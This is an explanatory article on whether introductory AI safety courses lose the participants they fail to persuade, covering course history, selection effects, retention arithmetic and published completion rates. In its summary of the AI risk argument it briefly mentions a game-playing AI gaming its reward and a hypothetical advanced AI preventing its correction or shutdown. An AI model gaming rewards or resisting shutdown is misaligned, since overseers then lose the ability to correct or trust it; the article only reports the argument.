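# Do introductory AI safety courses lose the people they fail to persuade?

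## Introductory AI safety courses and the question of who leaves them

Introductory AI safety courses are short programmes that teach newcomers the arguments that advanced artificial intelligence is dangerous and what people are doing about it. Almost all are free, and a few have paid their participants. Each week participants read a few articles or papers, then discuss them for an hour or two in a group of five to ten people with a facilitator who knows the field. Many courses end with a project that the participant chooses. Courses have usually lasted 7 to 12 weeks, at four or five hours a week, though the largest provider has recently cut this considerably. In most courses, a participant who stops attending loses only a certificate.

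Organisers often publish the share of participants who finish, and many survey the finishers about their beliefs and career plans. If people who find the arguments weak tend to drop out, those surveyed will disproportionately be people who liked the arguments, and the course will look more persuasive than it is.

### From a Cambridge reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a reading group. Newcomers could not follow the conversation and did not come back. Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge, a local branch of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good), discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at the university. Ngo drew up a curriculum, which led to a programme called AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI system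 that could learn any cognitive task a human can.

Ten organisers of local groups tried out the curriculum between January and March 2021. When the team opened a second round online that summer, they expected about 50 applications, got more than 250, and admitted 168 people. The programme ran for seven weeks, each with 90 minutes of discussion and about two hours of reading, followed by an optional project of roughly ten hours over four weeks.

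In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, a piece for his old Cambridge college, Bernardi recalls that he had planned to continue his own research while running the courses, but demand for them soon crowded it out. In August 2022 he and his colleagues founded BlueDot Impact, a non-profit, to run courses full time. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* advertised the team's February 2023 round, which had grown to the full twelve weeks, with eight weeks of reading and discussion followed by four for a project.

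BlueDot Impact has grown quickly since then. Its *About us* page lists 400 participants on a first course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, with monthly courses following in 2025. The page gives a total of over 10,000 people, while BlueDot's current course description gives 12,000. BlueDot does not define "trained" beside either total, so neither can be used as a count of people who finished.

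Student groups at Harvard and MIT adapted the curriculum differently. Their organisers explain in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups* that they thought participants tended to rush through reading assigned as homework, so in autumn 2022 they moved all of it into the meetings. Participants met eight times for two hours, alternating silent reading with discussion, and did no project. The MIT group still works this way. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes an autumn 2026 programme in which about ten people meet weekly with two facilitators, with dinner provided and no homework. Applicants for membership of the group need to have completed the programme or have equivalent experience, whereas in most places finishing has no such consequence.

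BlueDot Impact lets local groups use its course materials without asking, provided they run the course under their own name and credit BlueDot (*Running versions of our courses*, 2026). Around the start of 2024, it estimated that more than 100 groups were doing so. One current example is AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which has 10 to 12 places and runs over five Monday evenings, ending on 21 December 2026. Any figure for the introductory course therefore applies only to one organiser's version.

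BlueDot Impact's main course in 2026 is much shorter than the course it grew out of. Most participants start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours, either in five days or over five weeks, in groups of about eight. *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. BlueDot also offers courses on governance and biosecurity, and a two-hour self-paced introduction. The technical project is now a separate "sprint" that people apply for afterwards. These changes affect comparisons of completion rates across years, because someone taking a five-day course has far fewer chances to drop out than someone taking a twelve-week one, and a participant who would once have dropped out at the project stage now counts as having finished.

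The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, runs the *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, which has eight weeks of discussion and four of project work. Participants may use the project to critique AI safety claims they disagree with. In summer 2022, the Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme offered undergraduates $4,500 for completing nine weeks at 30 to 40 hours a week. A payment that large presumably gives unconvinced participants a reason to stay that the free courses lack.

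### The argument participants assess

In *The Need For Work On Technical AI Alignment*, Eth (2023) set out the reasoning BlueDot gave for running alignment courses. The argument is roughly as follows. AI systems able to do almost all human cognitive work are possible, since human brains already do it, and they may arrive within a few decades. Developers do not know how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals they intend. For example, one AI trained to score points in a boat-racing game ignored the track and circled to collect the same bonuses repeatedly. A system far more capable than people, with goals that conflict with theirs, would have reason to prevent anyone from correcting it or switching it off. It might well succeed, so a mistake in its goals could be permanent. Research and regulation begun early can reduce the danger.

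Eth grants that experts disagree considerably about this, and asks readers to accept only that there is a decent chance the timing is right. *Why we run our AI safety courses* (Jones, 2024), written for BlueDot almost two years later, is more urgent and treats radically transformative AI within ten years as a realistic possibility.

A participant can accept some of these steps and reject others. Somebody might agree that powerful AI is coming soon and still think that engineers will fix its faults as they appear, as they did with cars. The 2026 curriculum gives participants more claims to accept or reject. The unit on harms in BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* covers authoritarianism and biological misuse as well as loss of control, and at the end of the next unit participants consider objections and make their own assessment. A person could finish the course worried about engineered pandemics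 but not about AI systems taking over. A survey with a single question about AI risk doesn't show which claims persuaded people, so it may lump together people who disagree about most of the argument.

### Where a course can lose people

Courses begin to lose people before anyone enrols. People first have to hear of the course, and for years that depended on who their friends were. The organisers of the summer 2021 round promoted it on AI safety and effective altruism mailing lists, and BlueDot relied entirely on word of mouth until 2023. People then have to apply. BlueDot addresses its description of the AGI Strategy course to readers who already doubt that the companies building AGI have a serious plan for making it go well, and who want to change that, so someone who thinks the worry is overblown will probably stop reading.

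Admission comes next. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you*, BlueDot Impact says it rejects more than half of applications. It wants people who are already doing something, such as applying for jobs in the field or writing about it, and sends those who have not yet thought seriously about the risks to the two-hour introduction. Not every course is this selective. Lens Academy's *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling and Shaping AI Futures*, from August 2026, offered a free six-week course with no application process.

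The *intake* of a course is everyone admitted to one run of it. Some of them never attend, some stop after a few weeks, and some attend to the last session but hand in no project. *Attrition* is the loss of participants between admission and the end of the course, and *retention* is the share of the intake still taking part at a stated point. A *completer* is a participant who meets the course's own standard for finishing, and a *leaver* is one who does not. That standard varies a lot between courses. The Center for AI Safety's course requires both attendance and a project for its certificate, while the Harvard and MIT version had no project, so a person who attended every session but produced no project would be a leaver only in the first.

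The survey is the last stage at which people can drop out of the data. A participant can attend every session and then ignore the form. This *survey non-response* can remove completers as easily as leavers, so a survey "of completers" covers only those who answered.

Losses before admission affect how much harm attrition can do, although they are not themselves attrition. If promotion, self-selection and an admissions team have already filtered the intake for concern about AI, it may contain few sceptics to lose. An organiser will also learn little from such an intake about how the arguments strike people who were not initially concerned, even if everyone finishes the course.

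### Three claims inside one suspicion

People who suspect that these courses lose the unpersuaded usually have three things in mind at once:

1. Unpersuaded people leave more often than persuaded people.
2. Surveys of completers therefore overstate how many minds the course changes.
3. Graduates look more alike in their beliefs than the intake did.

Each needs its own evidence, and it is possible to be right about one and wrong about another.

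If introductory AI safety courses lose the people they fail to persuade, that is *selective attrition*, meaning that leavers differ from completers on the thing being measured, in this case belief about AI risk. The obvious test is to record participants' beliefs at entry and compare those who leave with those who stay. An attendance register alone is not enough because it doesn't record beliefs. Comparing beliefs at entry would still miss a participant who arrives with an open mind, finds the third week's reading unconvincing, and has left by the fifth, because her answers would look just like those of the people who stayed. To identify her, organisers would also have to ask about beliefs during the course or talk to people as they leave. Attrition could also be selective in the opposite direction, if people who already accept the argument get bored with an introduction to it.

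The claim about surveys depends on how the organiser calculates the change in belief. A *conversion* is a shift in one person's belief towards taking AI risk more seriously. If the organiser compares the average answer of everyone at the start with the average answer of the completers at the end, the difference combines conversions with a *composition effect*, which is the part of the change that comes from people leaving and would appear even if nobody had changed their mind. Comparing each completer's last answer with their own first answer removes the composition effect. But if people quit because the course was not persuading them, the average conversion among those who stayed is still higher than the course would have achieved across the full intake.

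Even without tracking down the people who left, a researcher can calculate how much their missing answers could change a result. *Worst-case bounds* are the lowest and highest values the result could take if everyone missing had answered one way or the other. When many people are missing, the bounds are often too wide to be much use, but they show how much a published figure depends on assumptions about people who weren't surveyed.

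Averages can't test the claim about uniformity. Testing it requires the spread of answers in week one and week eight, including how many people were at the sceptical end of the scale each time. A narrower spread in week eight would not by itself show that the sceptics had left, because eight people who read the same articles and discuss them every week for two months may come to agree.

Some participants leave for lack of time, because of exams, a new job or a discussion slot that falls at midnight where they live. Suppose 100 people enrol, of whom 60 take AI risk seriously and 40 do not, and exams cause 18 of the first group and 12 of the second to drop out. Of the 70 who remain, 42 take the risk seriously, which is still 60 per cent. The final survey is noisier because fewer people answer it, but it is not biased in either direction. The average change of opinion is also unbiased, so long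 as the people who ran out of time would have changed their minds about as much as the rest.

Dropout for lack of time skews the range of views among those who remain if it is related to belief, which can happen in two ways. First, busy people may hold different views to start with. If working engineers have less free time than students and are also more sceptical, the course will lose a larger share of its sceptics. Second, people make time for what seems worth it. Of two participants with the same deadline, one who finds the readings gripping may stay up late to finish them, while one who finds them thin drops out. This second effect is harder to spot because the person who left would truthfully say he was too busy.

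## How selective leaving shifts a group's beliefs when nobody changes their mind

When the least convinced members of a group leave, the group's average belief rises, even if nobody who remains changes their mind. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) compared this to a method physicists use to cool a gas. They hold the atoms in a trap that only the fastest can escape. Each escaping atom carries off more than the average energy, so the remaining gas is colder.

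Yudkowsky's essay *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* gives the example of a mailing list for transhumanists, who favour using technology to enhance human beings. A small left-wing faction insulted the libertarians on the list until most of them left or stopped posting, and the list moved to the left. Yudkowsky was recalling this from memory, so it is only an anecdote. This first stage changes a group's overall views purely by changing who takes part. He also expected a second stage, in which the people left behind change their minds because they hear fewer objections and talk each other into stronger views. A discussion group of eight that loses its one persistent objector could go through both stages.

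### Why people who hear the whole case tend to accept it

The economist Philip Trammell applied the same idea to arguments in a blog post. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) reproduced the core of it on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk.

Trammell imagines someone who meets an unusual claim and has to decide whether to look into it. (His examples are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and talent, and that Sikhism is true.) How compelling she finds the first arguments depends on their actual strength, plus a random error that averages out to zero across people. If they seem too weak, she stops. Otherwise she explains her remaining objections to whoever is making the case, hears a reply, and decides again. After a few rounds, most of the people still listening believe the claim. This can happen even if the claim is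 false, because only people who happened to find the earlier arguments convincing hear the later ones. If a random sample of people had to sit through every round, most of them might end up unpersuaded.

The effect is stranger when the argument is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose a seven-week course presents one step a week, 90 per cent of the people who hear each step accept it, and those who reject a step leave. Only 48 per cent of the intake (0.9⁷) reach the end, and all of them believe the argument. The other 52 per cent left over seven different steps. A believer who asks one of them why she left will hear an objection that nine in ten of the people who heard that step reject. He can correctly say the same of every other leaver's objection, even though most of the people who began the course rejected the argument.

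Selective leaving would produce agreement among those who finish whether or not the argument is sound, so their agreement is poor evidence that it is. The departures don't show that the claim is false either, because some people would reject a step of even a sound seven-step argument through random error. The number of people who leave because they are unconvinced is better evidence, if an organiser can distinguish them from people who leave for other reasons, such as exams.

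Some sceptics seem to stop early in the way Trammell describes. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* is based on interviews with 22 effective altruists who doubted the existential risk from AI or thought the movement overrated it. The interviewer was prompted by earlier casual conversations with other effective altruists, in which some sceptics gave well-reasoned arguments. Others relied on objections that the interviewer thought had already been convincingly refuted, but they had never come across the refutation and had stopped thinking about the subject. The interviewer could be wrong about those objections, and the well-reasoned sceptics show that a person can go further into the arguments and remain unconvinced.

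A course also differs from Trammell's model in ways that weaken the filter. Participants have committed to several weeks, and some sceptics will stay because they enjoy arguing or want the certificate. Some believers will leave. So the final group will seldom consist entirely of believers, and the size of the shift in the group's beliefs depends on how much faster sceptics leave than believers.

### Objections to the model

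Replying to Noosphere89, the LessWrong user Raemon disputed the idea that critics are mostly people who never heard the full case. Raemon had been slow to accept the argument for AI risk because it was complicated, and a clever arguer might make it sound right when it was wrong. Raemon came to accept it over about four years by reading critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, who did not seem to understand the main points. On this view, the critics engaged with the argument but did so badly, which is some evidence for it. Raemon added that some more recent critics had addressed most of the real points, and that their objections did not make the risk seem small, though some suggested different priorities for dealing with it.

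Noosphere89 granted that bad criticism is some evidence, but thought the selection effect was so strong and so hard to remove that anyone can learn only a limited amount from the state of the arguments. Raemon's evidence is about people who published a reply. Someone who drops out of a course in week three usually publishes nothing, and she may have had a better objection than the people who did. There is also a circularity, because Trammell's chain of steps would itself lead believers to find the critics unimpressive. This doesn't completely answer Raemon, though, since a reader who doesn't believe the conclusion can still check whether a critic has misstated the argument.

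Charlie Steiner, another commenter, questioned the assumption that people take arguments one at a time and quit when they reach a bad one. He suggested they might take in all the arguments at once, at different rates, and get fed up with the whole thing. Steiner thought this would make little difference to the conclusion, and he is probably right about the average belief of those who remain. The distinction matters more to an organiser who wants to find out why people left. If participants quit over particular steps, departures should cluster after the weakest weeks, and leavers should be able to name the step. If they tire of the whole case, departures will be more evenly spread, and a leaver may have no single objection to report.

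A harder problem for the model is that it suggests believers should change their minds easily. If they got through each step partly by luck, one more good objection should remove about as many of them as the last one did. In the seven-step example, an eighth step that one person in ten rejects would remove about five of the remaining 48. Yet most people expect committed believers in an unusual claim to be especially unlikely to change their minds.

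Newcomers' opinions seem easy to change. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, ran an informal online poll that asked Americans how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster, showed them an argument, and asked again. When the pollsters added counterarguments, the average change in people's answers reversed direction. One reader suggested following each counterargument with a response, which might reverse it again. If so, a person's opinion could depend a good deal on when she stopped listening. But the respondents had only just read the arguments, so the poll is no guide to how people would react after two months of a course.

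If committed believers are harder to move than newcomers, luck can't be the whole explanation. They may have started out more sympathetic, trusted the people making the case, or become attached to the conclusion after accepting it. The difference between luck and prior sympathy matters for a course because an entry survey can detect prior sympathy but not luck.

### Selection among the arguments themselves

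In Trammell's model, everyone could in principle hear the same arguments, but some people stop listening. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, raised a separate worry about which arguments people discover and pass on. A small, intelligent community has spent years developing the case that AI is dangerous, and he knew of no community that had put the same effort into the case against. Even somebody who read everything available and weighed it fairly would therefore find the case for danger better developed.

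Perfect retention would not fix this. All 100 participants could finish a course and answer the final survey, and 20 of them could still have changed their minds because the best counterarguments did not yet exist. Those 20 would be real conversions, with no composition effect.

The two kinds of selection can reinforce each other. Sempere quotes a member of Samotsvety, his forecasting group, who worried that neuroscientists, machine learning engineers and policy specialists look at the case for AI risk and lose interest. If asked for their reasons on the spot, they would probably give weak ones that people who work on AI risk could easily answer. They might produce much stronger objections if they worked on them for years, but people who think a subject is nonsense do not spend years on it.

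An imbalance in the effort to find arguments is serious when a debate is new, but less so once both sides have been arguing for decades, because the thousandth argument is less likely than the tenth to overturn the conclusion. Readers can also look for objections themselves. Sempere still put the chance of catastrophe at around 10 per cent, and was mainly objecting to estimates of 70 or 80 per cent.

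### The arithmetic of unequal retention

To see how large a composition effect can be, imagine a course that admits 100 people who take AI risk seriously (believers) and 100 who do not (sceptics). Nobody switches sides, but each week the course loses 5 per cent of its remaining believers and 12 per cent of its remaining sceptics. People in the course would find that difference hard to notice, because a discussion group with four of each would at first lose about one sceptic every two weeks and one believer every five.

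After seven weeks, about 70 of the 100 believers remain (0.95 to the seventh power) and about 41 of the 100 sceptics (0.88 to the seventh power), so the believers' share has risen from 50 to 63 per cent. An organiser who surveyed everyone at the start and only the completers at the end would see the share of people concerned about AI rise by 13 percentage points, even though nobody had changed their mind.

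The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of believers for each sceptic:

**odds among completers = odds at entry × (believers' retention ÷ sceptics' retention)**

The invented course starts with equal numbers of believers and sceptics (odds of 1) and keeps 70 per cent of the believers and 41 per cent of the sceptics. The ratio of these retention rates is 0.70 ÷ 0.41, or about 1.7, so the course ends with 1.7 believers for each sceptic, which makes believers 63 per cent of the group. With the same starting odds, the final share depends only on this ratio, so a course that kept 90 per cent of its believers and 53 per cent of its sceptics would also finish at 63 per cent, although its overall retention would be 72 per cent instead of 55. A good completion rate therefore does not by itself rule out a composition effect of this size.

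The effect of the same weekly losses depends on the group's starting mix of believers and sceptics. The table gives the spread of opinion as a standard deviation, counting each believer as 1 and each sceptic as 0. The spread is greatest, at 0.50, when the group is evenly divided.

| Believers at entry | Believers among completers | Spread at entry | Spread among completers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.46 |
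| 50% | 63% | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 87% | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If the intake is evenly divided, losing sceptics raises the average noticeably but barely changes the spread. If the intake is mostly sceptical, losing sceptics makes the group more varied, because the two sides become closer in number. Only a mostly convinced intake becomes much more uniform. Courses whose advertising and admissions already favour people worried about AI may have this kind of intake, but its average has less room to rise.

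Opinion narrows more when leaving is more selective. Suppose beliefs lie along a scale in a bell-shaped curve and everyone in the lower, more sceptical half leaves. The average rises by 0.8 of the original standard deviation, and the spread falls by 40 per cent. A course would have to drive out nearly all its sceptics to have this effect, and an organiser with entry data would notice at once.

### The most that leaving can explain

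An organiser who knows how many people took the risk seriously at entry, and how many finished, can work out the most that selective leaving could have raised the share of these believers, even without knowing who left. The effect is largest if every believer stayed. If *p* is the believers' share at entry and *R* is overall retention, they can make up at most *p* ÷ *R* of those who finished, or 100 per cent if that is smaller.

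Suppose 100 people start a course, half of them believers and half sceptics, and 71 finish. Even if all 50 believers finish, the other 21 finishers must be sceptics, so believers can make up no more than about 70 per cent of the group. If only 46 finish, all of them could be believers.

If the final figure is above the ceiling, some people must have changed their minds. If 60 of the 71 completers took the risk seriously at the end, at least ten of them must have been converted, because only 50 people in the intake held that view at the start. A figure below the ceiling doesn't show whether anyone was converted. The ceiling is well above what mild filtering would produce. To reach 70 per cent in this example without conversions, the course would have to lose 29 sceptics and no believers.

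High retention therefore limits how much leaving can shift a group's beliefs, even when nobody knows why people left. If 95 per cent of an evenly divided intake stays, leaving alone can raise the believers' share to at most 53 per cent.

### Splitting a before-and-after change

With entry answers from everyone and final answers from the completers, an organiser can separate the composition effect from the completers' own changes of mind. The apparent change is the completers' average at the end minus the whole intake's average at the start. Adding and subtracting the completers' own starting average splits it in two:

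**apparent change = (completers at the end − completers at entry) + (completers at entry − everyone at entry)**

The first bracket is the change in the completers themselves. The second depends on the leavers. The whole intake's starting average is *R* times the completers' average plus (1 − *R*) times the leavers' average, so the second bracket works out as:

**(1 − *R*) × (completers at entry − leavers at entry)**

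The composition effect is the share of people who left multiplied by the difference in average starting belief between those who stayed and those who left. It is zero if nobody leaves or if both groups started with the same average belief. The formula also works for average scores on a ten-point scale.

In the invented course, 63 per cent of completers were believers at entry, against 34 per cent of leavers (30 of the 89 who left). Multiplying this 29-point gap by the 45 per cent of the intake who left gives the 13-point composition effect. If the course had also persuaded a few people, so that 70 per cent of completers took the risk seriously by the end, the apparent change would be 20 points, of which 7 came from completers changing their minds and 13 from sceptics leaving.

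The 7-point change applies only to people who finished the course. If those who left would not have changed their minds at all had they stayed, the average change across everyone who started would have been about 4 points.

Removing the composition effect from a survey does not remove every effect of people leaving, because departures can also change the minds of those who stay, as in Yudkowsky's second stage. Suppose two people in a discussion group were persuaded partly because the group's best sceptic had quit. The formula counts their shift as part of the completers' own change. This is arithmetically correct, but the two might have stayed unconvinced if nobody had left.

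### Bounding the missing answers

Organisers often lack entry data, or have it only for the people who finished. They can still calculate worst-case bounds, using a method from the economist Charles Manski that does not assume the missing people resemble the rest. If the collected answers are accurate, the true value must lie between the two bounds.

Suppose the organiser of the invented course wants to know what share of all 200 people admitted would take AI risk seriously at the end. She has answers from all 111 completers, and 70 of them take it seriously. If none of the 89 leavers would, the share is 70 out of 200, or 35 per cent. If all of them would, it is 159 out of 200, or about 80 per cent. The range is about 45 points wide because about 45 per cent of the answers are missing. The true figure in this example is 50 per cent. If she reported the completers' 63 per cent as the figure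 for the whole intake, she would be assuming that leavers were as likely as completers to take AI risk seriously.

Survey non-response widens the range. If only 60 of the 111 completers returned the survey and 38 of those were believers, the completers' figure would still be 63 per cent, but the bounds would run from 19 to 89 per cent. For answers on a numerical scale, the same calculation sets the missing answers first to the bottom of the scale and then to the top.

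More data or assumptions can narrow the bounds. If the organiser knows that 30 leavers were believers at entry, and assumes that none of them would have stopped believing had they finished the course, the lower bound rises from 35 to 50 per cent. That assumption could easily be wrong, since a person may start with a vague worry about AI and lose it on reading the detailed case. Asking the leavers what they now believe is safer. Each reply narrows the range by half a percentage point, so replies from 40 of the 89 would reduce it to about 25 points, with no assumption about why the other 49 left.

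### When convinced people leave

These calculations also apply when believers leave faster than sceptics, which could happen if they get bored or find a job in the field. If the invented course lost 12 per cent of its believers each week and 5 per cent of its sceptics, believers would fall from 50 to 37 per cent of the group without anyone changing their mind. A survey of completers would then make the course look less persuasive than it was. If half the intake were believers and 71 per cent of participants stayed to the end, departures alone could put the final share of believers anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent.

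People who leave after being persuaded can also distort a comparison of each completer's first and last answers. A participant might arrive undecided, accept the argument in week three and drop out to work on a research application. She may be the course's most successful conversion, but she doesn't fill in the final survey, so the average change among completers excludes her.

Convinced people and sceptics can both leave the same course, and their effects on the group's average belief can cancel out. Suppose an intake of 100 has 30 convinced people, 40 undecided and 30 sceptical, scored 1, 0.5 and 0. Half the convinced people leave because they are bored, half the sceptics leave because they find the arguments weak, and all the undecided stay. Leavers and completers both had an average score of 0.5 at entry, so the composition effect is zero. But the standard deviation falls from 0.39 to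 0.33, and the group loses half of the people who would have argued the sceptical side. An organiser who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that beliefs had nothing to do with who left.

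## Attendance and completion records

Published completion rates for AI safety courses range from 17 to 93 per cent. Some of that spread comes from real differences between courses, but much of it comes from organisers counting different things. The rates published for BlueDot Impact's alignment course alone cover most of the range.

Jones (2024) reported attendance at several points in the March 2024 round of the AI Alignment course in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, and compared it with attendance in the next round in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024). Most of the other records come from local groups. Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment described their autumn 2022 programme shortly before it ended, and Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported on the 2025-26 academic year. AIS Collab Germany, which runs discussion groups for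 students and professionals, published figures for two of its courses.

Two other programmes gave participants a financial stake. Thomas Woodside managed the Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme of 2022, which paid its students. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, took a deposit from participants in Sydney and Melbourne. It teaches programming for safety research on Saturdays and is not an introductory course, but it shows how high retention can be.

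| Course | Starting number | What the organisers counted | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | 168 admitted, from 258 applicants | Attended at least 75% of discussions | About 120 (71%) | Course organisers |
| Machine Learning Safety Scholars, summer 2022 | 104 students | Graduated | 63 (61%) | Woodside |
| Harvard and MIT introductory groups, autumn 2022 | About 130 enrolled, from over 230 applicants | Still attending late in the term | About 60 (46%) | Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment |
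| Harvard and MIT governance groups, autumn 2022 | 15 | Still attending late in the term | 14 (93%) | Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment |
| BlueDot alignment course, February 2023 | Not stated | Attended last reading session; submitted a project | 44%; 17% | Jones |
| AIS Collab Germany, winter 2023 | 118 applied, 63 came at least once | "Successful" completion | 30 (25% or 48%) | AIS Collab Germany |
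| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Not stated | Attended last reading session; submitted a project | 71% or 74%; 36% | Jones |
| AIS Collab Germany, summer 2024 | 82 accepted, 60 came at least once | "Successful" completion | 38 (46% or 63%) | AIS Collab Germany |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Not stated | Attended session 8; submitted a project | 67%; 50% | Jones |
| TARA, March to May 2025 | 21 admitted, from 46 applicants | Attended 10 of 14 sessions and did a project | 19 (90%) | TARA |
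| Georgia Tech technical groups, 2025-26 | About 126 accepted | Closing group size as a share of starting size | 50% | Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative |
| Georgia Tech policy groups, 2025-26 | About 43 accepted | Closing group size as a share of starting size | 85% | Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative |

The February 2023 attendance figure is a best estimate, because BlueDot kept poor statistics at the time.

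Recent records are incomplete. BlueDot Impact offers a certificate to participants who complete *AGI Strategy*, but its description of the course gives no completion rate, so it is unclear whether the shorter format has kept more people in it. AIS Collab Germany accepted 312 people in spring 2025 and has left the space for completions blank. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, describes 16 groups of six to eight students at Georgia Tech in 2024-25 and estimates that fewer than 20 per cent of participants became engaged members of the society. This is not a completion rate, since a student can finish the course without becoming an engaged member.

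### One course, many completion rates

*Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) reports that 93 per cent of the people who confirmed a place on BlueDot's March 2024 course attended the first meeting, an icebreaker. About 74 per cent attended the last weekly reading session, 54 per cent the first project session and 39 per cent the last project session. By July, 36 per cent had submitted a project, and Jones expected late submissions to add one to three percentage points. *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) adds that about 30 per cent missed at most one session and that the average drop-out rate was 17 per cent. An organiser could accurately report retention as 83 per cent, based on the drop-out rate, or 36 per cent, based on project submissions.

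In July, Jones put attendance at session 8 at 54 per cent, but in October he put it at 71 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the October figure is for the last reading session. The June course had one more week of reading than the March course, so its session 8 corresponds to session 7 in March, for which Jones had earlier given 74 per cent. The difference between 74 and 71 per cent may come from a recount.

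Even when attendance was 71 per cent, 29 per cent of participants missed the session, though only 17 per cent dropped out of the course. Jones does not define dropping out, but he distinguishes it from missing a session while still enrolled. Out of every 100 participants, 17 might have left the course and 12 of the remaining 83 might have missed that week. That absence rate of about one in seven is unremarkable, since professionals, who had the best attendance, missed an average of 1.8 of about a dozen scheduled sessions, and undergraduates missed 3.2. If some of the 17 left later, during the project phase, ordinary absence accounts for more of the 29 absences.

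The same comparison at the end of the course shows how little the drop-out rate captures. About 61 per cent of participants missed the last project session. If only 17 per cent had dropped out, at least 44 per cent were still enrolled but did not come. Some of them had arranged to see their facilitator alone, and others skipped some sessions because they preferred to spend the time on their projects. But many had presumably stopped without telling anyone, and they matter as much to a study of selective attrition as the people who formally withdrew.

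### Who counts as having started

AIS Collab Germany's winter 2023 course had 118 applicants. Nearly all of them confirmed a place, but 55 never came. Thirty people completed the course, which is 25 per cent of the applicants and 48 per cent of the 63 who attended at least one session. In the summer 2024 course, 46 per cent of the people accepted completed it, as did 63 per cent of those who came at least once.

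The number of people to start from depends on the question. A test of whether courses lose the people they fail to persuade should begin with those who came at least once, because the discussions cannot have put off anyone who never attended. An organiser who compares answers on application forms with answers in a final survey also has to count the no-shows, because they add to the composition effect if they differ from the other applicants. They may well differ, since people who are only mildly interested in AI risk probably find it easier to skip the first meeting.

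AIS Collab Germany also changed its definition of an "active" participant. In the first two courses, it counted anyone who had attended a session. In spring 2025, it counted anyone with a place in a group, which was 236 of the 312 people accepted. The organisers considered this 76 per cent an improvement on 73 per cent in summer 2024, but a person can have a place in a group without ever attending.

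BlueDot's records have a similar problem. Professionals on the March 2024 course attended an average of 7.6 sessions, or 8.5 excluding those who attended none, which implies that about 11 per cent never attended. For undergraduates the averages were 5.9 and 7.6, which implies that about 22 per cent never attended. Both shares are higher than the 7 per cent of participants who missed the icebreaker. The averages probably cover everyone BlueDot accepted, whereas the icebreaker figure covers only people who had confirmed their place by sending in their availability. If so, the course lost a noticeable number of people between acceptance and confirmation, and the 93 per cent attendance figure for the icebreaker leaves them out.

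Woodside's total of 104 students, conversely, may include people who should not count as participants. Eight of the 41 who left had plagiarised, and four never submitted the first assignment or communicated with the staff. Excluding both groups would raise the completion rate from 61 per cent to as much as 68 per cent. At least two of the plagiarists appeared to have enrolled for the money with no interest in the content, so their departure is not evidence of how persuasive the course was.

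### Rules that turn an absence into a departure

BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, an earlier set of rules, required participants to attend every week and to join another group if they could not make their own. Someone who broke the rules might get a written warning, but BlueDot would remove people only "in very rare cases". For the March 2024 course, it introduced software to remove anyone who missed two sessions in a row. Because of a bug, the software wrongly removed some people and may have wrongly kept others. Jones could find no clear effect on absences.

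A rule that removes absentees from the register can raise the recorded attendance rate without anybody attending more. Suppose 100 people enrol and 70 come one week. If the organiser has already removed 20 absentees, attendance is 70 out of 80, or 88 per cent, instead of 70 per cent. The rule also makes some absences permanent that might have been temporary. On AIS Collab Germany's summer 2024 course, weekly attendance fell to about 38 per cent in weeks six and seven, then recovered to about 48 per cent. Some people had evidently been away and come back, and an automatic rule might have recorded them as leavers.

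In the same course, 38 people completed but only about 29 attended the last session. The second number assumes that the attendance percentages refer to the 60 people who came at least once. They must, because the opening figure of 78 per cent would otherwise represent more than 60 people. The organisers do not explain what counted as successful completion, but it cannot have required attending the final week. If BlueDot counted completion the same way, attendance at its last reading session would understate the number of people who finished the reading phase.

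Switching between groups also makes the attendance records harder to interpret. BlueDot received 1,052 requests to switch during the March 2024 course. Jones recorded an absence whenever a participant missed a scheduled session, even if the person made it up with another group that week. The absence figures therefore reflect disruption fairly well but are a poor guide to how much of the course people missed.

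BlueDot also disbanded groups that had become too small and moved their members elsewhere. In June 2024 this split people up or forced them to change their regular meeting time, and some told Jones that they found it frustrating. Other people's departures may therefore lead a participant to drop out because she cannot make the new time, whatever she thinks of the arguments. Disbanding would also inflate a retention measure based on group size, like Georgia Tech's, if an organiser left the disbanded group out of the average or added its members to another group's closing size.

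Completion can also mean earning a certificate. In March 2024, BlueDot gave one to participants who had attended almost all the reading sessions, or had attended most of them and submitted a project of at least moderate quality. BlueDot settled these criteria rather late, so they can't have given participants much reason to keep coming. Woodside let students graduate without the final project, for $500 less, and ended up letting them skip two assignments. TARA made its completion rule a condition for returning a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, and paid back 165 dollars to those who met it.

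### When and where attendance fell

If weak arguments were driving people out, attendance should fall while participants were hearing them. On the March 2024 course, attendance barely changed late in the reading phase, going from 75 per cent at session 6 to 74 per cent at session 7. It then fell by 20 points in one week, at the start of the project phase, when BlueDot had reshuffled the groups. Unpersuasive arguments are most likely to have had an effect earlier, before session 6, but the published figures do not show in which weeks the first quarter of participants became absent, apart from the 7 per cent who missed the icebreaker. The later drop could still have something to do with belief, since a half-convinced participant may be willing to read and talk but not to spend 20 hours on a project.

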